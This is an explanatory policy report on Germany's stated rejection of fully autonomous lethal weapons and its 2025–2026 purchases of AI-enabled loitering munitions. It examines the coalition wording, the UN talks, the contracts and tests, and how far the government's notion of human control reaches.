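# Germany's rejection of lethal autonomous weapons and its orders of AI-enabled loitering munitions

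## What did Germany reject in 2021, and does it still reject it?

Germany's declared policy is to reject lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control and work for an international ban on them. The Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) put that policy into their coalition agreement in 2021. Since 2025 the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have ordered loitering munitions that use artificial intelligence. Whether these orders are consistent with the policy depends first on what the parties rejected.

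A loitering munition is an unmanned flying weapon that can circle over an area before it dives into a target and destroys itself. Newspapers often call it a kamikaze drone or a one-way attack drone. Older armed drones, such as the Israeli Heron TP, fire a missile and return to base. A human operator can fly either kind remotely. Software can also take over part of the operator's work, such as steering a munition just before impact when the enemy has jammed its radio link.

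A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a binding definition. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by the research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), surveys the definitions in use. Most describe a system that, once someone has activated it, searches for, detects, selects, tracks and attacks targets by itself, without a human steering or confirming each attack. Under these definitions, a weapon can count as a LAWS even if a person launched it and chose where it flies.

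The definition does not require artificial intelligence (AI). *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (Fersen, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts some air-defence systems as autonomous weapons, along with tank-mounted devices that shoot at incoming projectiles. Many of these follow simple fixed rules. A weapon can also use a lot of AI while a human still picks the target.

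Human control means the human judgement and power to intervene that a state requires over the use of force. How much is enough is disputed, and no treaty settles it. Standards range from a person approving every strike to a weapon finding its own targets within limits that people set beforehand on the mission, target types, area and duration. The Deutscher Bundestag's research service notes that autonomous weapons do not in themselves violate international law, though whoever uses them must still distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm proportionate and take precautions. A state that rejects such weapons today therefore does so as a matter of policy.

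### The wording of 2021

The rejection is in the disarmament passage of the agreement's chapter on foreign and security policy: "Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab" ("we reject lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from human control"). A promise follows: "Deren internationale Ächtung treiben wir aktiv voran" (roughly, "we are actively pursuing an international ban on them").

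Both translations lose some of the German meaning. "Verfügung" is closer to disposal or command than to control. A thing is at my Verfügung if I can decide what happens to it. "Ächtung" literally means outlawing, and German speakers use it for moral stigma as well as legal prohibition. The parties did not name a treaty, forum or date.

The scope of the rejection depends mostly on how the relative clause is read. If the clause limits the rejection to certain autonomous weapons, the parties did not reject a weapon that someone can confine to an area or whose attack someone can call off, because it is not "vollständig" removed from human command. If the clause merely describes all autonomous weapons, the rejection is much broader. The grammar doesn't show which reading is correct, because German puts commas around both kinds of clause. Later governments have treated the clause as a limit.

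The March 2018 coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the SPD also points that way. In it, the parties wrote: "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab." They added that they wanted to outlaw such weapons worldwide. The 2021 coalition kept the sentence almost word for word but inserted "letale" (lethal) and "vollständig" (completely). "Letale" probably just follows the usual term in the UN talks. "Vollständig" is harder to explain as a mere edit of the wording, since it narrows the rejection to weapons over which humans have no say at all. The 2021 coalition also made the pledge on a ban firmer, from wanting one to actively pursuing it.

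A coalition agreement is the programme that German governing parties sign before they take office. It commits them to one another politically, but it is not law, no court will enforce it, and it lapses when the coalition ends. The coalition that signed the 2021 agreement broke up in November 2024, when the FDP left the government. After that, the rejection could remain government policy only if later governments restated it.

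### Armed drones were never part of the rejection

Four pages after the sentence on autonomous weapons, the same three parties agreed to arm the Bundeswehr's drones. They wrote that armed drones can help protect soldiers on missions abroad, and they promised to allow the arming before the next election. Their conditions were binding and transparent rules, attention to ethics and security policy, respect for international law, and a rejection of extrajudicial killings, by drone or otherwise. In the disarmament passage, they called for more international control of armed drones and promised early arms-control initiatives on AI in weapons. The only weapons they rejected outright were autonomous weapons completely beyond human command.

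This was a considerable step for the SPD. The 2018 coalition had agreed to lease the Heron TP, a drone that can carry weapons, but had left arming it to a separate Bundestag decision after a legal and ethical debate. As that decision approached in December 2020, the SPD leadership withheld its consent. Norbert Walter-Borjans, then party co-leader, argued that only a very thin line separates defending soldiers' lives from killing by joystick. Fritz Felgentreu resigned as the party's defence spokesman in the Bundestag over the refusal. The 2021 agreement ended the dispute within the party. In April 2022, some six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag's budget committee approved munitions for the Heron TP.

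That dispute was about killing at a distance. A crew on the ground flies the Heron TP and decides on each shot, so the sentence about autonomous weapons did not apply to arming it. Some opponents feared that remote control would lead to machines making that decision, and the loitering munition, which can steer itself in its last seconds, gives more reason for that fear than the Heron TP did. But nobody in the coalition had promised to forgo armed drones.

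### The same position under two governments

The clearest statement of the policy after 2021 came in February 2025, when the SPD and Green minority government, in its last weeks, answered a parliamentary enquiry on new military technology. Such an enquiry is a list of written questions that the government must answer in a published document. In question 33, the CDU and CSU, then in opposition, asked whether Germany would join an agreement restricting autonomous weapons even if the United States, Israel, Russia and China stayed out, and if so, how it would prepare its forces for an enemy like Russia under those restrictions.

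The federal government's reply, *Rolle neuer Aufklärungs- und Wirkmöglichkeiten in der Bundeswehr* (Bundesregierung, 2025), supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate outside human control. It favors regulating other weapons with autonomous functions. This keeps the 2021 wording but makes explicit that the ban would cover only fully autonomous weapons outside human control. The reply also backs a legally binding instrument on LAWS, which the 2021 coalition agreement had not mentioned.

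The government did not really answer the harder part of the question. It replied that the Geneva talks must include all relevant actors and the military powers that lead in technology to produce anything effective. That is a reasonable view of arms control, but it does not commit Germany to going ahead without the United States or Russia.

Another answer in the document shows that the rejection had little to do with AI. The CDU and CSU asked about 4,000 drones for Ukraine that the press had described as AI-guided kamikaze drones, and the German government replied that it did not consider them fully autonomous weapons. When the opposition asked whether the Bundeswehr itself owned loitering munitions or planned to buy them, the government put its reply in a classified annex. Its first contracts for loitering munitions followed two months later.

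The CDU and CSU, which had asked that sceptical question, returned to power in May 2025 with the SPD as junior partner and now had to take a position of their own. Their coalition agreement lists artificial intelligence and unmanned systems, including combat-capable ones, among the technologies that the Bundeswehr should adopt faster. The new government still kept the old policy on autonomy. *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (Fersen, 2026) reports that the government told the Bundestag in April 2026 that it distinguishes three classes of weapon and wants to ban only fully autonomous systems beyond human control. Axel Fersen, who writes for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, is a critic of the policy, but the account agrees with the 2025 answer on this point.

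How much the ban would cover depends on the official definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The definition, agreed with the foreign ministry, is in a footnote to a defence ministry concept paper on artificial intelligence that has been in force since April 2026. According to Fersen, a weapon must meet every condition in the definition to count. Its primary purpose must be to apply lethal force only against people. It must also, without any human influence or control, perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it.

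The ministry's definition covers a much smaller class of weapons than the working definition that the parliamentary research service found most common. The common definition depends on whether a human confirms each attack, while the ministry's depends on whether humans have any influence at all and adds a learning requirement that most missiles and munitions would fail. Because of its restriction to persons, the ministry's definition, read literally, also excludes a munition built mainly to destroy crewed tanks, however much its software decides. Fersen asks which existing or planned device would meet the whole list, and it is hard to think of one.

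### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

Germany has pursued its promised ban in two places. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution but resolutions on such matters are not binding, it voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons of December 2023 and December 2024. Fersen, citing the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, later reported that 163 states supported an agreement and listed Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel as opponents. Germany is not on that list.

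The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Germany and France jointly propose a two-tier model in which states would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate all others with autonomous functions. The ICRC also wants two tiers but would ban far more. It would prohibit every autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can reliably predict and every one that attacks people, and would put strict limits on the rest. A system that finds and attacks soldiers within an area an officer has marked on a map could be banned under the ICRC's proposal but regulated under the German and French one.

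From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands worked on what its mandate called elements of an instrument, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by early September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, more than half of its membership.

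The experts finished at the start of September 2026, after a night of bargaining in which the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording. Germany joined the consensus, as Fersen notes. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign Stop Killer Robots, complained that the last hours had badly diluted three years of work, including the definition of an autonomous weapon and the safeguards for civilians. We can infer little about what Germany wanted from its agreement, because a government can accept a weak compromise either because it likes it or because the alternative is no agreement.

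In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to open negotiations. Germany did not co-sponsor the proposal. States often back proposals they do not sponsor, so this is weak evidence of reluctance, but it fits poorly with a pledge to pursue a ban actively.

The proposal went to the convention's review conference in November. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference still agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States above all. Two weeks earlier, the Deutscher Bundestag's research service had already called a binding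 protocol rather unlikely for the same reason.

Germany could hardly have forced another outcome under the consensus rule, even if it had pushed harder. But in February 2025 it insisted on a process that includes all the leading military powers, so the ban it wants depends on the consent of the states least willing to give it. For at least two more years, then, no treaty will define which autonomous weapons the Bundeswehr may not buy, and the German government will decide for itself where to draw the line against fully autonomous weapons.

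## What did the Bundeswehr order, and on what terms?

The Bundeswehr bought its first loitering munitions in spring 2025, for trials. In 2026 it signed framework contracts with three German companies. Such contracts set terms and a ceiling, and the buyer then orders weapons in stages. The defence ministry has said little about these purchases, so the public knows the prices and quantities mostly from journalists who saw budget papers or talked to insiders.

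### The trial contracts of April 2025

In 2024 the opposition party AfD asked the government about the 4,000 AI-guided drones that the Munich company Helsing was co-producing for Ukraine with German funding, and whether the Bundeswehr would get something similar. In its reply of 10 January 2025, *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the government confirmed only that it was examining a purchase of AI-supported drones or comparable weapons. It said it knew of no German experience with such drones.

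On 4 April, less than three months later, ministry spokesman Mitko Müller announced that Germany had signed two contracts for loitering munitions, its first purchase of explosive drones. According to AFP's *Germany says adding explosive drones to weapons arsenal* (2025), Müller did not name the suppliers and said that people would still decide on the weapons' use.

The German defence publication hartpunkt, citing several sources, identified the weapons as Helsing's HX-2 and the OWE-V, now called Virtus, from the Berlin start-up Stark. *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*, Calibre Defence's English version of the hartpunkt article, reports that the ministry still would not identify the makers on 10 April. Helsing's vice-president of sales, Simon Brünjes, confirmed the company's order in July to journalists including Fiorenza, who reported it in *Bundeswehr is procuring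 HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*.

The minority government of SPD and Greens signed these contracts before Friedrich Merz became chancellor on 6 May 2025. Two of the three parties that wrote the 2021 rejection therefore also made the first purchase. Boris Pistorius of the SPD was defence minister at the time and kept the post under Merz, so the change of government does not explain why Germany started buying these weapons.

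### The military case

The argument for ordering loitering munitions came mainly from the war in Ukraine. Both armies there attack with them, and in April 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's chief of defence, called them a game changer in modern warfare. German officers visit Ukraine often, and the defence ministry told hartpunkt that companies whose weapons are used there learn which jamming works against those weapons.

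The Bundeswehr lists quick reaction, precision and a longer range than artillery shells among the advantages of loitering munitions, and considers them cheaper and easier to produce than larger drones, according to Fiorenza in *Bundeswehr procures loitering munition, and together with Latvia and Norway, anti-tank mines*. They are also slow, unprotected and sensitive to weather, so the Bundeswehr wants them alongside tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. According to DroneXL (2025), they should help close gaps in suppressing enemy air defences and hitting mobile targets. A mobile launcher can drive away before a shell lands, but a loitering munition can circle overhead and wait for it or follow it.

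The first loitering munitions go to Panzerbrigade 45, to deter Russia. Germany is stationing this armoured brigade permanently in Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr's 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions* argues that the brigade's Leopard 2 tanks and Puma infantry fighting vehicles would probably match their Russian equivalents, but that Russian units have gained vast experience in finding and striking targets at range. The brigade had no strike drones.

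The ministry also had a reason to buy many weapons before it knew whether they were good enough. Armies usually test a new weapon in small batches and order in quantity later. Army Recognition's *Germany Modernizes Military Arsenal with Mass Procurement of Loitering Munitions* (2025) describes how the Bundeswehr instead wanted to give the troops a large number at once. Soldiers would spend a year working out how to fit the weapons into their tactics, and the leadership would then decide whether to buy more, add suppliers or choose something else. Learning how a battalion should fight with a munition takes many more of them than testing whether it flies, particularly since every real strike uses one up.

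Brünjes estimated that in a war the Bundeswehr would need 120,000 HX-2s, or 2,000 a day, to last the 60 days until industry could raise production, and 200,000 in stock to allow for bombed depots. Brünjes was selling the HX-2, so the estimate deserves some suspicion, but it suggests how quickly an army could use up an order of a few thousand.

### Failed strikes in autumn, good results in December

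Stark's Virtus did badly in its first publicised trials. It failed twice in a Bundeswehr evaluation in Germany in autumn 2025. The *Jerusalem Post*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that one drone left its flight path and came down among trees after a battery fire. Days later, at a British Army exercise in Kenya, Virtus missed both targets, and insiders told *Handelsblatt* that the company left the range early. Stark called the failures a normal part of developing a new system.

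The HX-2 reportedly hit its target in five of 14 deployments in Ukraine. Some drones had trouble taking off, and others lost their connection under electronic jamming. Bloomberg, citing a German military presentation, reported in January 2026 that Ukraine was holding off on further orders. According to DroneXL, Helsing denied the report and said that several Ukrainian units still wanted the drone.

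In early December 2025, the Bundeswehr tested both weapons at the army's combat training centre in the Altmark, in eastern Germany. Bloomberg's sources said the weapons performed well. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that Breuer spoke of a hit probability above 90 percent.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Fourteen launches are too few to establish a hit rate. If each had the same chance of success, five hits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. A German training area can hardly reproduce the Russian front, so Breuer's figure is probably better evidence of whether the guidance works than of how many munitions would reach a target in a war.

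Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, had also wanted a contract. Bloomberg's sources said it could not present a working demonstrator in these tests. The ministry went ahead with the two start-ups.

### The budget committee's conditions

The Bundestag's budget committee must approve every arms contract above 25 million euros, so the ministry sent it papers on the larger contracts in February 2026. *Germany awards Stark and Helsing contracts to deliver next-generation strike drones* (Page, 2026) summarises these papers, which reached the *Financial Times*. Helsing and Stark would each get a first order of 269 million euros. Options could raise the total to 1.46 billion for Helsing and 2.86 billion for Stark, or 4.3 billion together. The number of weapons was blacked out, and the higher ceiling for Stark remained unexplained.

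On 25 February the Bundestag's budget committee approved the first orders, worth about 540 million euros in total. It capped each contract at 1 billion euros instead of approving the higher proposed ceilings, as Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports. The cap reduced the potential value of Helsing's contract by about a third and Stark's by almost two thirds.

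Accounts of the cap differ on two points. C4ISRNet's *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) treats the billion as an addition to the first order rather than a limit on the whole contract. It is also unclear when the ministry must return to parliament. Table.Media mentions renewed approval only for purchases above the cap, whereas C4ISRNet says any further purchase needs lawmakers' consent. The German news agency dpa supports the stricter version. Its account, carried in StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy*, says the ministry must report to parliament before it can get approval to buy more.

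Under the contracts, the weapons must pass the Bundeswehr's tests of safety, function and effect before troops may use them. The contracts also set criteria for breaking off the purchase, and "innovation clauses" require both companies to keep delivering upgraded versions. These clauses make sense for a technology that changes as fast as drones do in Ukraine, but they also mean that the weapons' software will change after parliament has approved them.

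The conditions that journalists reported concern money, technical maturity and parliamentary oversight, and none of them limits how autonomously the weapons may operate. The Greens brought up the US investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark during the committee's discussion.

### How many weapons, and at what price?

Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the first orders cover 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus. No other outlet gives quantities, and the ministry has not confirmed either number.

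The quantities are plausible. At roughly 270 million euros per contract, they work out to about 63,000 euros for each HX-2 and 123,000 for each Virtus. It is unsurprising that a Virtus would be about twice the price, since it weighs close to 30 kilograms at take-off and the HX-2 only 12. Helsing said in 2025 that its first factory could build 450 HX-2s a month, enough to produce 4,300 in less than ten months. When STARK (2026) announced its contract, it referred to "several thousand" systems within two years of successful qualification.

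The actual price per weapon is probably lower, because the money also pays for other things. The official description, quoted in Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* (2026), includes training equipment, peripheral systems and documentation. Peripheral systems could mean launchers and control stations, but the description does not specify. The sums may also include value-added tax.

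A bigger uncertainty is how much of this the Bundeswehr has firmly ordered. In November 2026, Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* described the firm orders as covering qualification only. If so, the first stage should deliver the 6,500 weapons only after testing ends, and Germany could still decide not to buy most of them.

The price per hit matters more to an army than the price per weapon. According to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), the Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25 percent of its loitering munitions to hit under combat conditions. At exactly 25 percent, a hit takes four munitions on average and costs about 250,000 euros with the HX-2 or 490,000 with Virtus, still far less than a modern tank. A crew would have to launch about eight to have a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. The 25 percent planning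 figure is far below Breuer's 90 percent and even below the HX-2's five out of 14 in Ukraine. It helps explain why the ministry, according to dpa, planned to buy tens of thousands of the munitions in total.

### Rheinmetall's contract

Rheinmetall caught up within weeks. On 19 February 2026 it demonstrated its FV-014 with live fire at the national drone test centre in Cochstedt (Stickney, 2026, *Germany Conducts Live-Fire Trials of Rheinmetall FV-014 Loitering Munition*). The ministry then proposed to buy the weapon for up to 2.4 billion euros, and the budget committee approved a purchase on 15 April.

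Rheinmetall signed its framework contract a week later (Fiorenza, 2026, *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*). The FV-014 carries a 4-kilogram warhead up to 100 kilometres and can stay in the air for 70 minutes. The first call-off is worth about 300 million euros. The contract includes an option for tens of thousands more munitions, but it does not give the ministry the money to buy them. Rheinmetall values the framework contract in the billions, but Andreas Schwarz, an SPD member of the budget committee, had said in February that the company would get the same spending plan as the other two.

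With Rheinmetall's contract, the first orders of 2026 come to about 840 million euros. Having three suppliers spreads the risk that one weapon fails, but the brigade may have to train on three weapons and keep them all supplied.

### Live warheads and the first deliveries

When the committee voted in February, neither Virtus nor the HX-2 had completed the Bundeswehr's tests with live warheads. The procurement office had arranged the contracts so that development, testing and preparation for service could partly overlap. In April the trials moved to the Ohrdruf training area in Thuringia, where the Bundeswehr combined reconnaissance drones with loitering munitions and hit stationary and moving targets, according to SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI powered drone network* (2026).

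Virtus passed its tests with live warheads in late August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The procurement office tested whether the weapons reliably hit a given target and whether the warhead worked on impact. It carried out much of the testing at its weapons range in Meppen and published photographs of both munitions just before they struck a tank. Höller (2026) points out in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Virtus has overcome the problems of 2025.

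Qualification was still under way in late November. The procurement office nevertheless expected the first deliveries before the end of 2026, so that training could begin, and planned to equip Panzerbrigade 45 from 2027, according to a statement in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). Rheinmetall plans to deliver its first FV-014s in the first half of 2027. Stark has two years from Virtus's qualification to complete delivery, so its last weapons may not arrive until the end of 2028 or later.

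The brigade has already tested the weapons. On 17 November, some 3,800 soldiers from eight NATO countries began Freedom Shield, the Bundeswehr's largest combat exercise in Lithuania so far, as Linnemann (2026) had announced in *Brigade 45 „Litauen" testet Loitering Munition*. At the Rūdninkai training area, near the Belarusian border, the brigade used loitering munitions in an exercise for the first time. The head of the army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, watched and called it an important step, according to the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). HX-2 and Virtus munitions with inert warheads hit their tank targets.

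## How does the government square the orders with its rejection?

The government argues that the orders fit the rejection because the Bundeswehr's loitering munitions stay under human control. It has made this argument in pieces, mostly in replies to parliamentary enquiries. Together they amount to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Germany rejects only weapons that are completely removed from human control.
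2. The loitering munitions it buys stay under human control.
3. The orders therefore break no commitment.

The conclusion follows if "human control" means the same thing in both premises. Later governments have interpreted the 2021 sentence in line with the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second, and on how much a person must do for a weapon to count as under human control. If launching it into a chosen area is enough, the munitions easily meet the standard, but then the rejection covers hardly any weapon an army would want. If a person must decide on each strike, the rejection covers much more, and the government would have to show that the munitions never attack without such a decision.

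### What the government told parliament

The government first used the argument about weapons that went to another army. The AfD asked in an enquiry whether the 4,000 Helsing drones for Ukraine were lethal autonomous weapons of the kind that Germany wants to outlaw. The government replied in January 2025 that they were not, because they were not fully autonomous weapons completely beyond human command. It used "fully autonomous weapon" and "LAWS" interchangeably.

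The AfD, citing the Swiss newspaper *NZZ*, had described a drone that compares its sensor readings with stored data on tanks, guns and command posts, then dives on a match without a further order. Such a drone would be a LAWS under the common definition. The government merely took note of the description. It also declined to say whether the drones could rank several possible targets, or whether anyone could call off an attack already under way. It argued that Russia would learn from such details what Ukraine's forces can do. That is a good reason for secrecy in wartime, but without those two facts nobody outside the government can check whether the drones stay under human control.

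A month later the CDU and CSU asked whether the same drones had a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a weapon strikes only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it can strike by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it can strike without anyone approving the attack or watching to stop it. The government only repeated that the drones were not fully autonomous. On calling off an attack, it referred to its earlier refusal to answer. At most, this reply rules out drones with a human out of the loop.

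The January reply also suggests that "Verfügung", the word in the 2021 rejection, might require little. Asked about accidental hits on civilians, the government answered that the drones pass into the "Verfügungsgewalt" (power of disposal) of the Ukrainian military on delivery, and that Ukraine is responsible for using them lawfully. Here the word means only that an army has the weapon and decides what to do with it. In that sense, every weapon in a depot is under human command. The government probably did not mean this as a definition, but it used the same word in April 2026 to describe what it rejects.

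That later reply, the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), comes closest to stating the whole argument in one place. The AfD had asked how Germany could call in Geneva for bans while helping NATO develop technical standards for the same systems. The government restated its position and named the three classes of weapons on which it is based: weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control.

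The reply gives no examples and does not assign the HX-2 or Virtus to a class. Regulated weapons differ from banned ones in being under human control, so one must already know whether the HX-2 is under human control to classify it. The classes therefore restate the first premise without supporting the second.

The government called the introduction of AI weapons necessary for the future of the armed forces and their ability to defend the country. It counted AI-supported loitering munitions among the technologies that make NATO's deterrence credible. When the AfD asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government said it could assess this only case by case.

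### Control without a person at every step

The government's fullest account of human control is the defence ministry (BMVg) concept paper on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). A public version appeared in August. The paper defines LAWS narrowly and also addresses the more useful question of what counts as control.

The ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction. It says people take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires them to. How much human involvement is necessary depends on the setting, and it may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

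The BMVg then lists what Germany and France think human control consists of. People must be properly trained, understand how the weapon works and reacts to its surroundings, and be able to assess and observe its reliability. They must set the rules for its use and define each mission precisely, including its goal, types of target, duration and area. They must also test and certify the weapon, review its legality, take responsibility for using it and keep it within a chain of command.

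Nearly all of this can happen before launch. The list is open-ended, but it does not include seeing the target or the ability to call off an attack. Control in this sense lies mostly with the people who test the weapon and plan the mission, and only partly with the soldier at the screen.

This standard is still demanding in some respects. A weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict would fail it, however closely an operator watched. The ministry also requires a new validation whenever developers retrain an AI system, which matters for munitions whose makers must keep delivering upgrades. But the ministry wants to consider how norms shift in crises and wars and to adapt its ethical principles if necessary, so the standard could become looser when the Bundeswehr starts to use these weapons in combat.

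Official statements for a wider public sound stricter. On its page about ethical standards for AI, the Bundeswehr (2026) says that people should continue to make the important decisions, with AI systems supporting them. The concept paper similarly describes AI as a tool for decision-making, not an autonomous decision-maker. But an officer who draws a box on a map has also made an important decision, so these statements would settle the matter only if they specified that choosing each target is one of the decisions reserved for people.

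The investigative newsroom Correctiv put this question to the ministry. According to *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), a spokeswoman replied that the decision to use military force stays with humans, but that how far semi-autonomous functions may go depends on the individual case. She gave two examples. Once a human releases them, a ship's defences could fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. Weapons could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction, to help rescue isolated soldiers.

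The ship example is fairly conventional, since navies have long had automatic defences against missiles, though an attack boat, unlike a missile, may have a crew. Suppressive fire goes further because there are usually people in an enemy position. The spokeswoman did not specify which steps of an attack a human must take, from finding and tracking a target to selecting and striking it.

Eckert contrasts this with a government answer from 2020, which required a human to decide on, control and be responsible for the use of a weapon "as such", with its limits and conditions. It added that the decision to use lethal force must stay with humans. This sounds stricter but was already ambiguous, because the German word for use, "Einsatz", can mean a whole mission or a single strike. The ministry's assurance in April 2025 that people would decide on the use of the new munitions has the same ambiguity.

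### What the software in the munitions does

Much of the software is there because an enemy can jam the signals a remotely piloted drone uses. The drone needs a radio link to send video and receive commands, and it often relies on satellite signals to know where it is.

The HX-2 navigates without satellites by using an on-board computer with stored maps to identify landmarks, according to Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine*. It compares live camera images with a digital map. This raises no real problem of control, because a weapon that can determine its position can more easily stay where its operator wants it.

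Target recognition is harder to square with the rejection. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* describes software that recognises, re-identifies and engages targets, even after jamming has cut the link. Re-identifying a target means finding the one the operator chose again, for instance after the drone has turned or a cloud has blocked its view. This lets the munition do its own terminal guidance, steering itself through the last stretch before impact.

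In December 2024, the defence publication Janes inferred from Helsing's information that the HX-2 should still be able to search for, identify and engage targets after losing contact with its operator, if it is immune to electronic warfare as the company maintained. A munition that searches can find a target that nobody has picked. Janes based this inference on a marketing claim, so it is weak evidence of what the HX-2 does in German service. But software that can find a particular tank again can probably also find another tank of the same type. Whether it may attack that second tank could depend on a software setting or a rule of use, and an outsider cannot see either by looking at the weapon.

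When Helsing (2024) unveiled the HX-2, it announced that a single human operator could also control a swarm of them through its Altra software. Altra combines data from reconnaissance drones and human spotters into one picture of the targets and helps assign weapons to them, as Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* explains. Operators can time the strikes so that munitions arrive together and overwhelm the defences. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf described the aim of combining Altra with another company's command software as "less operators and more drones", according to Janes.

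Accounts of the human's role in using the HX-2 differ. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that Helsing sees it as a weapon that can complete missions without human input, with an operator on the loop. Navy Leaders says a human stays in the loop for all strike decisions. Both can be true if the operator first approves a target and then only supervises the flight. But once the link to the drone is lost, the operator can no longer supervise or stop it, and the earlier approval is the only human decision.

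Stark has disclosed less. In its February 2026 announcement of the Virtus contract, the company gives a range of over 130 kilometres and a flight time of up to 90 minutes, and explains that soldiers can reuse the munition in training because it takes off and lands vertically. The announcement does not mention target recognition, jamming or who decides on a strike.

The best public description of how the Bundeswehr uses its loitering munitions comes from Wiegold (2026), a journalist who runs a German military blog. In *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, he writes that a human has so far monitored how the munitions acquire and assign targets, but that the software does much of this work and the operator only confirms or approves the steps. If jamming then breaks the contact, the weapon continues its final approach autonomously. This supports the second premise for current practice, but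 it does not show that the munitions can only work this way or that the contracts forbid other uses.

### Four test cases

Four imagined attacks show how far the official wording reaches. They are illustrations, not reported uses of the HX-2 or Virtus.

Suppose an operator picks out a tank, and the link breaks before the munition hits it. The software keeps tracking the tank and steers the munition into it. The official wording of the rejection does not cover this case, because a person chose the target and the weapon was therefore not completely removed from human control. Most stricter standards would probably allow it too. Wiegold quotes the Bundestag's research service, which reports a demand that a weapon without a link should attack only a specific target identified beforehand, within a very small area and a very short time. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, who has served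 as an expert in the UN talks, concludes that the Bundeswehr's munitions therefore pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly.

The government has not published how long a munition may fly on alone. At the HX-2's top speed of 250 kilometres an hour, the last two kilometres take about half a minute, which leaves little time for the scene to change. Twenty kilometres take almost five minutes, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the tank. The tank might also drive into a wood, and the software might find a similar tank on the other side. If the munition attacks that second tank, it has chosen a target itself. According to the research service, semi-autonomous weapons that lose their link usually crash or destroy themselves, depending on how they are programmed. The ministry could remove much of the doubt by publishing what its munitions do when they lose both the link and the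 target.

If the software finds the tank and proposes an attack, and the operator approves it, the official wording also clearly permits the strike, since a human confirms it individually. How much judgment that approval involves depends on whether the operator has enough time, a clear picture and a realistic option to refuse. An operator who gets a new proposal every five seconds is mostly pressing a button. The BMVg requires staff to be able to check AI proposals for plausibility and spot faulty ones, but its public concept sets no minimum time for this and no maximum number of proposals per operator. Helsing advertises Altra's automatic suggestions as a way to reduce the operator's workload, which could leave more attention for each decision or let one person handle more attacks.

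The government's argument is hardest to sustain when an officer only sets the limits of an attack. Suppose the officer marks an area of ten square kilometres, selects "tanks" as the target type and allows 30 minutes. The munition then finds a tank and attacks it without further human approval. This is a lethal autonomous weapon under the definition that the Bundestag's research service found most common, but it is probably not a fully autonomous one under the German wording, because the ministry counts setting the target type, duration and area as elements of human control. If the other conditions on the ministry's list are met, Germany would want to regulate this weapon rather than ban it. The ship the spokeswoman described works in much the same way, fighting incoming boats by itself once a human has released its defences.

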